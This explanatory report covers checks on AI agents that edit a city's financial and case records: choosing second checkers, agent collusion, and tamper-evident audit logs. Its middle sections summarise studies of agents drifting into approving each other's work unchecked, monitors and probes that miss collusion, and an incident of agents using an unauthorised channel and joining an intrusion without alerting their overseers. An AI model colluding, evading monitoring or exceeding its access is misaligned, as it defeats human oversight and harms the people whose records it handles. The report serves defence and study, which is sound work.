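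The results are mixed partly because a recorded double check may involve little checking. In *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that nurses carried out the required checks in about half to nearly all cases, depending on the setting. The second nurse did not always work independently. In the simulation *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff completed a median of one of the seven double-check items.

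A reviewer can check a step and still miss the error in it. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* recorded 29 errors that the nurses could still have caught at the double check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses checked the incorrect step but did not notice that it was wrong.

Sharing a task can also make each person try less hard, which psychologists call social loafing. Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective* argues that this is why mandatory double checks fail. It cites an evaluation in which a service stopped requiring double checks for high-risk drugs and followed 4,417 children over 40 months. Errors, hospital deaths and length of stay did not increase, although other changes during that period could have hidden an effect.

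A second human reviewer can still be useful. 2 Minute Medicine's *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events* summarises a randomised trial in which two emergency doctors regularly cross-checked each other's cases. Adverse events fell significantly, mainly because there were fewer near misses.

How the second person checks seems to make a large difference to how many errors they catch. ISMP recommends that each person work through the check without knowing the other's result. In one simulation it cites, nurses using a checklist caught 15% of wrong-patient errors, but 80% when the checklist told them to verify the patient's identifiers. ISMP also expects a second person to catch random slips, such as a miscalculation, more often than errors caused by a confusing label that both people read. Harbour's credit note is an error of the second kind.

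For the city, this means giving the officer the original document and asking them for the amount and type of entry before showing them what the agent entered. A few checks like this will probably catch more errors than requiring a signature on every write.

### Comparing the four checkers

| Checker | What it sees | What it tends to miss | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh instance of the maker's model | The document and the entry, without the maker's reasoning | Misreadings that come from the model itself | One more run of the model |
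| Different model | The same material | False documents, and cases that mislead most models | One more run, a second supplier, and staff time for false alarms |
| Fixed rules | Fields and outside records that software can compare | Anything that nobody wrote a rule for | Very little per write, but staff have to write and update the rules |
| Person | The document, local knowledge, and whatever a phone call can establish | Errors that look like what they expect, especially in a long queue | About six minutes for a full check |

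An office adding a second checker should compare candidates on the errors that its existing checks miss, because the candidate with the best overall score may be the wrong choice. Suppose the city collects 100 errors that its agents made in earlier months, and fixed rules catch 50 of them. A different model catches 60, but the rules already caught 45 of those, so the two together catch 65. A person catches only 40, but the rules missed 30 of those, so the person and the rules together catch 80.

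### A rule for each type of write

Under the city office's earlier division of work, fixed software runs exact tests, and people handle the writes that the office cannot undo or check against an outside record. For other checks that require reading, a different model at least as capable as the maker should answer a specific question about the original document.

A fresh instance of the maker's model can filter out slips before any of these checks, but the office should not count it as the second party. In the city office, the rule gives these assignments:

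| Write | Checker | What the checker compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice with a purchase order | Fixed rules | The order, the delivery confirmation and the total billed so far |
| Invoice without a purchase order | The department that ordered the work | Its own knowledge of what it ordered and received |
| Change of a supplier's bank account | Purchasing officer, after fixed rules put the change on hold | The number the supplier reads out over the phone |
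| Release of a payment run | Fixed rules, then the finance officer | The invoices and any recent changes of account |
| Match between the ledger and the bank | Fixed rules | A statement that comes directly from the bank |
| Write-off | Accountant | The bank statement and the original invoice |
| Routine case note | Different model | The original letter or recording |
| Stopping or cutting a benefit | Caseworker | The original evidence and the claimant's own account |

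## When agents approve each other's work without checking

Even a well-chosen checker catches nothing if it approves entries without looking at them. Human checkers sometimes do this because they are part of a conspiracy, which is common in the frauds that investigators uncover. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases from around the world.

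| People who took part | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

The survey asked each examiner about the largest case they had recently investigated, so it may overstate how often fraud involves several people. The losses also don't prove that accomplices make a fraud bigger, because a big fraud may need more people. But ACFE plausibly suggests that people acting together can get past controls more easily. Many accomplices are outsiders. Examiners named other employees 48% of the time and suppliers 29%, and dividing duties among staff does little to stop a supplier who sends false bills.

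Separation of duties is not meant to prevent collusion. NIST's explanation of its AC-5 control, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, refers only to reducing the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion". The Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties* describes the benefit more exactly, saying that anyone attempting fraud would have to collude with at least one other user.

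The protection therefore depends on the risk that a colleague who is asked to collude will report the request. The survey suggests that this risk is real, since tips uncovered 43% of the frauds and more than half of the tips came from employees. Two agents, however, can gradually begin approving each other's work without checking it, even if neither proposes doing so. There may then be no request to refuse or report.

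### A game with a rule that nobody can meet

Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) demonstrated this drift in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, using a game in which two agents check each other's work. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, used the same game to look for a remedy. A run has ten episodes, each with five steps:

1. Each agent does its own task with software tools, such as analysing code or extracting a record. The tool calls leave a raw log.
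2. The agents exchange five rounds of messages, each at most 200 characters long.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule allows an agent to accept only if it has received the other's complete, unaltered log.
4. The software shows both agents whether their verdicts matched the truth, and awards 10 points for each verdict that did.
5. Each agent writes a private note about what happened and keeps it for later episodes.

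Five messages hold about 1,000 characters, but the logs typically run from 3,000 to 17,000. A log that long can't be sent in full, so the rule allows only a rejection.

The agents start out following the rule. In one run, an agent twice rejected its partner's work and then learned that the work had been correct. By the fourth episode, it had written itself a note that a missing log shouldn't automatically mean rejection, and it accepted its partner's work. Its partner had reached the same conclusion, and from then on the two accepted each other's work without checking it.

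In 93.6% of runs across ten models, both agents at some point accepted without checking the log. Using ten of the task sequences, Luo and colleagues found that the share of episodes in which both agents accepted ranged from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6, which did best on the tasks, was at 82%, so choosing a more capable model does not prevent this.

The private notes seem to matter a great deal. In the published runs, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted work without the log. Agents that had been rejecting work switched to accepting it the next time in 63.8% of cases after such a note, compared with 11.4% after any other kind of note.

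The second approval had almost stopped catching errors, though it is fair to ask whether approving the work was a failure, since the rule was impossible to satisfy and most of the work was correct. In Luo and colleagues' own runs of Qwen3.6-27B, 26 of 200 answers (13%) were wrong, and the agents accepted 21 of those 26. Following the rule would have stopped all 26 wrong answers but also blocked the 174 correct ones.

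An office could create the same problem by accident. In the city office, a different model checks routine case notes against the original letter or recording. If the checker's tool returns only the first page of a long transcript, the checker can't clear any of the longer cases without breaking its instructions. Somebody will complain about the backlog, and the complaint may end up in the checker's memory.

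### Why accepting blindly pays

Luo and colleagues show that accepting without evidence earns the most points. Suppose the partner's work is right with probability *p*, and the agent has no log to help it decide. Accepting earns 10 points when the work is right, for an average of 10*p*. Rejecting earns 10 points when the work is wrong, for an average of 10(1 − *p*). With *p* at 0.87, accepting earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting earns 1.3. Accepting earns more points on average whenever the partner is right more than half the time.

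An obvious fix is to penalise an agent for accepting bad work. To find out how large the penalty must be, Luo and colleagues switch to a simpler scale on which a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one costs 1. Accepting bad work costs a further λ (lambda). The average rewards are then

accept: p − (1 − p)(1 + λ)

reject: (1 − p) − p

Accepting still pays better as long as

λ < (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

At *p* = 0.87 the right-hand side is 11.4, so rejecting is the better choice only if the penalty exceeds about 11. On the game's scale, that is a penalty of about 57 points on a verdict that can earn 10.

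| How often the partner is right | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 87% | more than 11.4 |
| 95% | more than 36 |
| 99% | more than 196 |

The city office's agents get 99% of their writes right, so the office would be on the bottom row. As agents improve, blind acceptance goes wrong less often, so the penalty for each failure has to grow to compensate, and any fixed penalty eventually becomes too small.

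Luo and colleagues instead reward a verdict according to the evidence behind it:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Full log arrived, verdict right | +1 | +1 |
| Full log arrived, verdict wrong | −1 | −1 |
| No full log | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, an agent scores one point more by rejecting than by accepting, no matter how reliable its partner is. Once the log arrives, a correct verdict scores more than a rejection without evidence, so an agent can't get the best score by rejecting everything.

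They used this reward to train Qwen3.6-27B on 192 short runs. The agents still saw the original, misleading feedback during the game; only the training signal changed. The share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65.0% to 1.0%. The agents' accuracy on their own tasks stayed about the same, at 86.5% compared with 87.0% before training. Maintaining it took a separate reward for getting those tasks right, and a version trained without that reward did worse on them in an early comparison.

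The trained agents rejected more, so they were told over three times as often as the untrained agents that a rejection had been wrong. They still wrote a note relaxing the rule after 32% of these corrections, down from 78%, but they seldom acted on the notes. The result also held when Luo and colleagues reworded the rule and changed the message limit.

Training reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. In a version of the game where the full log could be sent, trained agents still accepted work without it in 21% of verdicts, down from 35%, even when the check ignored formatting differences. The method also requires a rule that software can test, such as whether a document arrived in full, and someone who can retrain the model. An office that rents its model from a large company will have to rely on its own set-up instead.

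### Breaking the habit once it has formed

An office may discover the problem only after its agents have been approving each other's work for weeks. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested what would stop agents that had already started doing this. He had pairs of agents play a version of the game limited to checking code until each had twice accepted the other's work without the log. He then saved each pair's history and resumed it several times, changing one thing each time. Of the 45 pairs, 15 for each of three models, only nine had started colluding through an explicit agreement.

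The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted without the log.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents told that rewards have stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, rewards stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
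| One agent replaced, rewards continue | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both memories wiped, rewards stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, rewards continue | 12% | 79% | 16% |

Removing the reward had surprisingly little effect on collusion, although pairs had needed it to start colluding. Pairs that never received a reward did not collude in ten episodes. Even for GPT-6-Luna, the notice that rewards had stopped lowered the collusion rate in only eight of the 15 pairs.

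The penalty is a harder test of the incentive explanation because it applied to every acceptance without the log, even when the work was correct. An agent could therefore never gain by accepting without the log, and rejecting was the better choice however often its partner was right. The agents mostly went on accepting. They had only four episodes to notice the penalty, and the unexplained version appeared only as a lower score. But naming the violation in an audit message made a large difference to only one of the three models.

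When rewards were off, replacing one agent ended mutual approval because the newcomer rejected everything. The agent that stayed still accepted unchecked work in 73%, 99% or 56% of its verdicts, depending on the model. When Cahyono told the remaining GPT-6-Luna agents that they had a new partner, the figure was still 73%. When rewards continued, newcomers learned to accept unchecked work too. Even when the newcomer ran a different model, mutual approval returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs.

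Wiping both memories ended collusion in every pair once the rewards had stopped. While rewards continued, most DeepSeek pairs soon colluded again, so a wipe alone may only delay collusion. The wipe also has to be complete. When Cahyono deleted only the past messages, only the private notes or only the reasons given for each verdict, collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted part.

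The most reliable remedy was to make the rule possible to follow, and it worked without anyone having to catch the agents first. Cahyono told the colluding agents that complete logs could now be sent, then gave one agent in each pair faulty work. In three sets of 45 cases, the partner accepted the faulty work 0, 0 and 2 times, about as rarely as agents with no history.

Cahyono studied only pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes, and pairs that take longer may stop more easily. His agents also kept full transcripts, whereas many real agents keep summaries. The percentages may not apply in an office, but it would be unwise to assume that a stern instruction will be enough to stop collusion.

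### Staff rotation and its equivalent for agents

Banks move staff between jobs and make them take leave partly to break up arrangements of this kind. In ACFE's survey, organisations that required job rotation or leave had a median fraud loss of $65,000, compared with $128,000 at the others, and found the fraud in eight months instead of 12. Only 27% of organisations had such a policy, and those that did probably had other good controls too, so the policy may explain only part of the difference. Still, ACFE found that perpetrators who refused to take holidays caused a median loss of $250,000, among the highest of any group, which fits the idea that some frauds need constant attention.

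Cahyono's results suggest that rotation can help even when the replacement agent is another copy of the same model. A fresh copy rejected unchecked work that its predecessor had been accepting, because the habit was in the predecessor's memory and not in the model. Bringing in a new person helps in a human office for the same reason.

A clerk who takes over a colleague's desk and finds something odd can tell a manager, but the newcomer in the game could only reject work. Its rejections made its partner somewhat stricter in two of the three models, but in all three the partner still accepted unchecked work more often than not. An office that rotates its agents therefore needs to send the newcomer's refusals to a person. A sudden rise in refusals after a change of checker is a good reason to review what the old checker approved.

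Agents are easy to replace, so the office can rotate the maker and checker together, even daily. The new instances must not inherit their predecessors' notes, because the old instances could then still influence the work. Before wiping an agent's memory, the office should save a copy that the agents cannot read, since an investigator may need it.

### What another agent's approval is worth

If two agents can drift together, an office might consider adding a third, or a tenth. Suppose that each agent, acting alone, lets through a fraction *q* of bad changes. Suppose also that in a fraction *s* of cases something sways all of them at once, such as a misleading message from the orchestrator or a habit recorded in a memory they share. With *n* approvers, the fraction of bad changes that gets through is

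s + (1 − s)qⁿ

With *q* at 10% and *s* at 5%, one agent lets through 14.5% of bad changes, two let through about 6.0%, and three let through 5.1%. Adding more agents can't bring the figure below 5%, and that minimum would be higher if the agents also made the same honest errors. If the office instead adds a person to the two agents, and that person also misses 10% of bad changes but isn't exposed to the same influence, the figure falls to about 0.6%.

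The figures are invented, but a large group of agents could be influenced in practice. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI test used an unauthorised shared channel, and about 700 of them joined an intrusion into another company's systems. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), investigators found none that had alerted OpenAI.

Not every group of agents will necessarily behave this way. The checking game is artificial. Its agents could not look up the evidence themselves, and its scoring penalized them for following the rule. Few offices could score every verdict within minutes, because they don't find out that quickly which entries were right. Models also differ. Gemma 4 31B had no episodes of mutual blind acceptance in six of its ten runs. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026), some agents refused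 to join a secret plan to steer a committee's vote when given the choice.

Agents can't be relied on to refuse, though. In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) instructed agents running on older models to defraud other users of a simulated social network. Only one model, Llama-3.1-405B, often refused. The fraud was more successful when the fraudulent agents could share information privately.

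For an ordinary office, the more likely danger is that agents gradually stop checking without planning to, as in the checking game. A second agent's approval is still worth having for routine writes, since it cuts errors by at least half when the agents actually check. But for a sensitive write, the office should count all approvals from agents that share a memory, a channel or an orchestrator as one.

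### How much a monitor can detect

An office could let agents approve freely and have a monitor watch for collusion, but the monitor may not detect whether an agent has decided to collude. Some researchers have reported near-perfect results with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its words, but Mohsin and Rahman found that these probes mostly detect whether an agent has been told to collude.

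They showed this by adding agents that received the instruction and refused it. A published type of probe scored 0.46 at telling colluders from refusers, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Their own best probe scored 1.00, but only 0.61 once they removed the instruction from the model's input. Another probe, trained on agents' free choices, did better at 0.73. When set to raise a false alarm in 1% of honest discussions, it caught 45% of the attempts to collude.

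Detecting collusion from the agents' messages is no easier. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued openly for the group's secret choice before the vote. The best message-reading monitor Mohsin and Rahman could build caught 5% of attempts at the same false-alarm rate.

Probes are a poor fit for an office because a customer who rents a model usually cannot see its internal activity. Also, in the checking game nobody tells the agents to collude, so a probe for that instruction would detect nothing.

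It is also hard to tell from approval rates whether an agent is still checking. The city's case agent makes 2,350 routine entries a month. If 1% are wrong and the checker stops nine in ten of those, it approves 99.1% of all entries. If it stops checking, it approves 100%. Hardly anyone would notice a rise of less than one percentage point, but the number of wrong entries reaching the files would rise from about two a month to about 24.

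An approval given without evidence is much easier to detect than a conspiracy. Luo and colleagues detected such approvals with a simple program that cut each log into 50-character pieces and counted the log as delivered if at least 99% of the pieces appeared in the partner's messages. The city's approval service could similarly record whether the checker received every page of the original letter, and refuse approvals from a checker that did not. This can't show that the checker used what it received, but the same kind of rule would have stopped every improper acceptance in the game, whatever the agents' reasons.

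### Designing the checks

The checker must be able to get the evidence its rule requires. Before an agent starts work, the office should give it the longest letter, recording and contract on file and confirm that each arrives complete. The checker should fetch the original itself instead of asking the maker to pass it on. Besides "approve" and "reject", it needs a third answer, "could not check", which sends the item to a person. If that happened to 2% of the routine case notes, a caseworker would have 47 to review each month, which would take nearly five hours at six minutes each. A higher rate suggests that the tool needs fixing.

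Nothing should reward the checker for agreeing with the maker. It should not be scored on how fast it clears the queue, the share of entries it approves, or how many of its refusals turned out to be unnecessary. Managers still need to know about unnecessary refusals because they waste staff time. A person can study them and revise the written instructions, which is safer than feeding each result back into the checker's memory. The checker also should not see the orchestrator's target of clearing the backlog by Friday.

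Each check should begin in a new instance with no memory of earlier checks. The maker should communicate with it only through the fixed fields of a proposal, which leave no room for comments about how such cases usually go. Luo and colleagues report that restricting the agents' history reduced collusion in the original study, but point out that memory is what makes long-running agents useful. A checker without memory won't recall that Harbour's credit notes look like its invoices. The office can put that fact in written guidance, provided a person approves each addition.

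Finally, every sensitive change needs approval from somebody outside the group who has the power to veto it. One dependable reviewer can be enough. When Luo and colleagues paired a trained agent with an untrained one, both accepted in only 8.5% of episodes, compared with 65% for two untrained agents. The untrained agent in the mixed pair still accepted without the log in 69% of its verdicts. This works only where every approval is required, because under a two-out-of-three rule, two agents that had stopped checking would outvote the one that hadn't.

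In the city office, the outside approver is the officer already responsible for that type of change to the records. The officer should work from the original documents, and the orchestrator must not be able to instruct the officer.

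## Keeping a log in which later changes can be detected

An officer's approval can settle a dispute a year later only if the office can produce a record of it and show that nobody has changed it since. In the city office, the executor, not the harness, should send an entry to the log for each change it writes to the records. The log should sit on a server that neither the agents nor the finance staff administer.

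### What each entry holds

Suppose the case agent notes that a claimant missed an interview. The log entry would hold these items:

| Item | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 5,021 | A gap in the numbers reveals a missing entry |
| Agent and instance | Case agent, the process that started at 09:10 | Finding other work from the same run |
| Old and new values | Interview of 3 March: "scheduled" to "missed" | Undoing the change, and knowing what people saw before it |
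| Approval grant | None, since this is a routine note | Linking a sensitive change to the officer's decision |
| Policy version | 12 | Judging the change by the rules in force that day |
| Time | 4 March, 09:12, by the log server's clock | Putting events in order |
| Result | Written | Separating changes that happened from attempts |

The policy version is easy to leave out of a log entry. Suppose the office lowers its approval threshold for invoices from $5,000 to $2,000 in May. In June, an auditor reviewing a $3,000 invoice from March will find no approval grant, and without the version number, the missing grant will look like a violation.

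The log should include the result of each approved change, because the change can still fail, for instance if the database is down. Jing's system appends separate entries for the decision, the execution, the receipt and the closing of the item. If a program crashes halfway, the later entries are missing, so the auditor knows where to look. Software should add each entry as the event happens, because a summary written at the end of a task may omit a failed step.

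### Correcting an entry without erasing it

A bookkeeper who finds a wrong entry leaves it in the ledger, adds an entry that reverses it, and then adds the correct one. For Harbour's $1,200 credit note, which the invoice agent entered as a bill, the ledger would show +$1,200, −$1,200 and −$1,200. The balance is then correct, and anyone reading the ledger can see the mistake and how it was corrected.

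A case file can work the same way if each correction points to the entry it corrects. Suppose the claimant did attend the interview, but at another office:

| Entry | Date | Change | Points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,021 | 4 March | Interview: "scheduled" to "missed" | |
| 5,437 | 9 March | $600 benefit: "active" to "stopped", approved by a caseworker | 5,021, as the reason |
| 5,688 | 12 March | Interview: "missed" to "attended", with the other office's sign-in sheet | 5,021, which it corrects |
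| 5,689 | 12 March | Benefit: "stopped" to "active", effective from 9 March | 5,437, which it corrects |

The case file now shows the right values, but the log still shows that the caseworker acted on a note that read "missed". The claimant may need that evidence to recover a late fee on the rent. If somebody had overwritten entry 5,021 instead, the benefit would seem to have stopped for no reason, and the agent's mistake would be missing from the office's error count.

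The pointers also help limit the damage, because when someone corrects entry 5,021, software can list every later entry that relied on it. The office would find the stopped benefit this way. Agents should read the current case file rather than the raw log, where one of them may find the old note and copy "missed" into a new summary.

### Write-once storage

The most direct way to protect a log is to write it on something that nobody can rewrite. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, point out that cryptography can reveal a deletion, but preventing one takes hardware such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. They mention that Cliff Stoll, who tracked an intruder through a computer network in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

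Write-once storage prevents changes to what is on a disk, but it doesn't stop someone from replacing the disk. An administrator could copy the log to a new disk, leave out one entry and throw the old disk away. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) notes that the security of commercial write-only devices depends on the device operating correctly. In a cloud service, "write-once" is usually a software setting, so an auditor should find out who can change it.

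### Hash chains

A hash chain makes alterations detectable on any kind of storage. Each entry gets a fingerprint that depends on the entry and on the fingerprint before it:

Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ)

Here *Xᵢ* is entry number *i*, *Cᵢ* is its fingerprint, *H* is a hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. Each fingerprint therefore depends on every entry up to that point.

A toy hash function shows the effect. The chain starts from zero, and for each new entry the function multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the entry's dollar amount, and keeps the last four digits. Somebody then changes the second amount from $18,400 to $14,800.

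| Entry | Original amount | Stored fingerprint | Amount after the change | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $415 | 0415 | $415 | 0415 |
| 2 | $18,400 | 1265 | $14,800 | 7665 |
| 3 | $2,730 | 1945 | $2,730 | 0345 |

An auditor who recalculates the chain finds that the fingerprints stop matching at entry 2. The third fingerprint is wrong too, although nobody changed the third entry. The toy function can easily miss a change, since $28,400 would give the same last four digits as $18,400. With a real hash function, such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a second entry with the same fingerprint.

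However, because the calculation needs no secret, the log's operator can change the amount, replace 1265 with 7665 and 1945 with 0345, and give the auditor an unbroken chain. An ordinary computer can do this for a million entries in seconds. Only someone who had written down the original value, 1945, beforehand could detect the change.

A checkpoint is a copy of the log's latest fingerprint and entry count, held by someone outside the organization. If the log server sends one to an outside auditor every evening, and an operator rewrites a March entry in June, the changed log will not match about 90 of the auditor's fingerprints. The operator can still rewrite entries added since the last checkpoint without being detected. With 10,000 entries a month, that is up to about 330 entries with daily checkpoints and about 14 with hourly ones.

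The auditor also has to use the checkpoints. Crosby and Wallach argue that a log is not tamper-evident if its operator knows that nobody will check a given fingerprint. Checking a hash chain requires every entry between two checkpoints. This is practical for an auditor who is allowed to read every entry, since the city makes only 120,000 writes a year. A claimant who wants to verify one entry can't check it this way, because they have no right to see anyone else's.

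### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree allows such a check. Software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those in pairs, until a single hash remains. This last one, the root, serves as the checkpoint. In a log of eight entries, the hashes look like this, where "1–4" stands for the hash that covers entries 1 to 4:

```
                    root
                /          \
            1–4              5–8
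           /    \           /    \
        1–2     3–4      5–6     7–8
        / \     / \      / \     / \
       1   2   3   4    5   6   7   8
```

Suppose the claimant has entry 3 and has obtained the root from the outside auditor. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the log server sends three hashes: 4, 1–2 and 5–8. The claimant's software then does the following:

1. It hashes entry 3.
2. It joins the result to hash 4 and hashes the pair, which gives 3–4.
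3. It combines that with 1–2 in the same way, which gives 1–4.
4. It combines that with 5–8 and compares the result with the auditor's root.

If the two match, the log contains entry 3 exactly as the claimant has it, and the claimant has not seen any of the other seven entries.

An inclusion proof, which shows that an entry is in the log, grows by one hash each time the log doubles in size. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof is 640 bytes long. The city's log would take about eight years to reach a million entries. In a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's prototype needed about 3 kilobytes of data to prove that an event was present, compared with 800 megabytes for a hash chain.

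An auditor needs to check whether today's log still begins with everything that was in yesterday's. Suppose the auditor kept the root from when the log had four entries, and the log now has eight. The old root is the same as hash 1–4 in the larger tree. The log server sends hash 5–8, and the auditor combines it with the old root. The result must equal the new root. If somebody had changed entry 2, hash 1–4 would be different, and the operator could not find a value for hash 5–8 that combines with the old root to give the new one.

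This second kind of proof, a consistency proof, needs more hashes when the old log's size was not a power of two. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) gives an example in which proving that a seven-entry log extends a three-entry one needs four hashes. For a log of a million entries, a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes.

The specification is for public logs of website certificates, the files that let a browser confirm which site it has reached. Anyone who owns a web address can check the logs for certificates issued for that address without their request. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed receipt with the time. If the certificate is later missing from the log, the receipt is evidence against the log's operator.

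The city's executor should collect the same kind of receipt for every entry and then request an inclusion proof. Otherwise the log server could acknowledge an entry and store a different one. The log would be fast enough for the city. Crosby and Wallach's prototype added and signed 1,750 events a second on one processor core in 2009, and at that rate the city's monthly writes would take six seconds.

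### When an operator shows different logs to different readers

A dishonest operator can pass all these checks by keeping two logs. Suppose the outside auditor sees a log in which an officer approved Harbour's new bank account, while the council's investigator sees one with no approval. Each log has valid fingerprints, and each new root extends the one that reader saw the day before, so neither reader finds anything wrong.

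Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that an operator who shows different versions of the log to different readers defeats the auditing in their specification, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Readers can discover the fraud only by comparing their signed checkpoints. If two checkpoints both cover 5,437 entries but have different roots, the operator's signatures prove the deception. Crosby and Wallach suggest that readers share checkpoints with each other, or that the operator publish them where everyone sees the same copy, such as in a newspaper.

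Outside witnesses can also make the comparison before anybody relies on a checkpoint. Each witness keeps the last checkpoint it signed and signs a newer one only after receiving a valid consistency proof between the two. Readers reject any checkpoint without enough signatures.

If each checkpoint needs signatures from *k* of *n* witnesses, two conflicting checkpoints need 2*k* signatures in total. An honest witness signs at most one of the two, so the operator needs at least 2*k* − *n* dishonest witnesses to get both signed.

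| Witnesses | Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Requiring four signatures out of five is probably the best of these options, if the city can find five willing witnesses. It might ask its outside auditor, the county records office and three neighbouring cities. Witnesses have little work to do, and the records stay confidential, because a witness receives only hashes. The city should count witnesses by who controls them, as it does for approvers, so five servers under one IT administrator count as one witness.

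### Keys that the log server destroys

An intruder who takes over the log server at two in the afternoon could rewrite that day's entries before the evening checkpoint. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, describe a cheap way to protect entries that predate a break-in. Their earlier conference paper sets out the steps, which in outline are these:

1. The log server and a separate trusted computer start with the same secret key.
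2. For each new entry, the log server extends the hash chain and uses the current key to compute a tag for the latest fingerprint. Nobody can compute a valid tag without the key.
3. The log server hashes the key to get the next key, and permanently erases the old one.

An intruder who breaks in after entry 5,437 finds only the key for entry 5,438. The intruder cannot reverse the hash function to recover earlier keys, and so cannot make valid tags for altered versions of earlier entries. The trusted computer still has the first key, from which it can compute all the others and check every tag.

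The intruder can delete old entries, but the trusted computer will detect the gap when it next receives the log. Entries written after the break-in have no protection, because the intruder controls what the server writes. The scheme also assumes that the server was trustworthy at the start. An operator who kept a copy of the first key could forge the whole log, so the city still needs witnesses.

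Schneier and Kelsey add that the scheme is unnecessary if a fast, reliable and secure connection to the trusted computer is always available, because the server can send each entry there at once. The city office probably has such a connection most of the time, so it should copy every entry to a second server immediately and treat the disposable keys as a backup for when the connection fails.

### Entries lost before they reach the log

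None of these methods reveals an entry that the log never received. This can happen without any dishonesty, as Jing found when several programs wrote to one log file at the same time:

| Programs writing at once | Entries lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

The losses produced no error messages. The test also left 12 damaged entries, and the software that read the log skipped such entries without a warning. Jing then had each program lock the file, write its entry in one piece and wait until the entry was on disk. After that, no entries disappeared in five repetitions with one, two, four and eight programs, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

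The test ran on a single Windows computer and made the programs compete for the file, so an ordinary office would lose a smaller share. The city's agents average about one write a minute during working hours, so they would seldom collide, and the extra delay per write hardly matters. Collisions are most likely during a bulk import or at the end of the month, when gaps would do the most harm.

A hash chain would not have revealed the lost entries, because if two programs read the same last hash and one then overwrites the other's entry, the remaining entry still links correctly to the one before it. Numbering the entries would reveal the loss, as it does with bank checks, provided that each program numbers its own entries before sending them. If the log holds the payment software's entries 411 and 413 but not 412, then 412 was lost. A daily job should look for such gaps and count the lines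 it cannot read.

Long logs also become slow to search. In Jing's system, finding the oldest of 50,000 entries took 676 milliseconds, and finding a recent one took 164. Reading the file from the end cut the time for a recent entry to under a millisecond, but the oldest still took 228. The city would reach 50,000 entries in five months at one entry per write, or in just over a month at four entries per write. It should index the log from the first day, because somebody will be tempted to switch off an approval check that gets slower every month.

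### Write-once storage or an audit trail under US securities law

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used to require stockbrokers that kept their records electronically to use only write-once storage. Since January 2023, they have been able to use an audit trail instead.

FINRA's *Exchange Act Rule 17a-4 Amendments* (2022), a summary from the brokerage industry's own regulator, lists what the trail must contain:

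- every change to a record and every deletion, in whole or in part
- the date and time of each action
- the identity of the individual who acted, "if applicable"
- whatever else is necessary to show that the record is authentic and to recreate the original

According to the SEC's fact sheet, a system that uses an audit trail must allow a firm to recreate an original record that somebody has altered, overwritten or erased. This requirement makes the audit trail a real alternative to write-once storage. A firm may use write-once storage for some records and an audit trail for others.

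The rule does not bind a city, but the same split would suit one. The supplier file has to change, so it needs an audit trail, and the trail itself can go on write-once storage. The city should be stricter than the rule in two respects. The words "if applicable" could allow a firm to leave the identity blank when software made the change, but the city should name both the agent and the person who instructed it. Also, none of the four items requires a fingerprint held outside the firm, so an office could meet all four and still be unable to show that its own administrator had not rewritten the trail.

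The system must also automatically verify that it stores records completely and accurately. A log that silently dropped one entry in ten would not comply, even if it protected the remaining entries well.

### Erasing personal data from a permanent log

A log that nobody can edit may conflict with a person's right to have data erased. If the city office were in the European Union, a claimant could ask the office to delete a note it no longer had a legal reason to keep, but the log would still hold the old and new values.

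The EDPB (2026), the board of Europe's data protection authorities, addresses the same difficulty in guidelines it adopted in July on blockchains (append-only records that many computers hold jointly). It says that an organisation cannot use technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking data protection law. It generally advises keeping personal data out of the permanent record and putting there only something that can later prove what the data were.

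In the city's case files, this would work as follows:

1. The words "scheduled" and "missed" go into an ordinary database, together with a random secret key for that entry.
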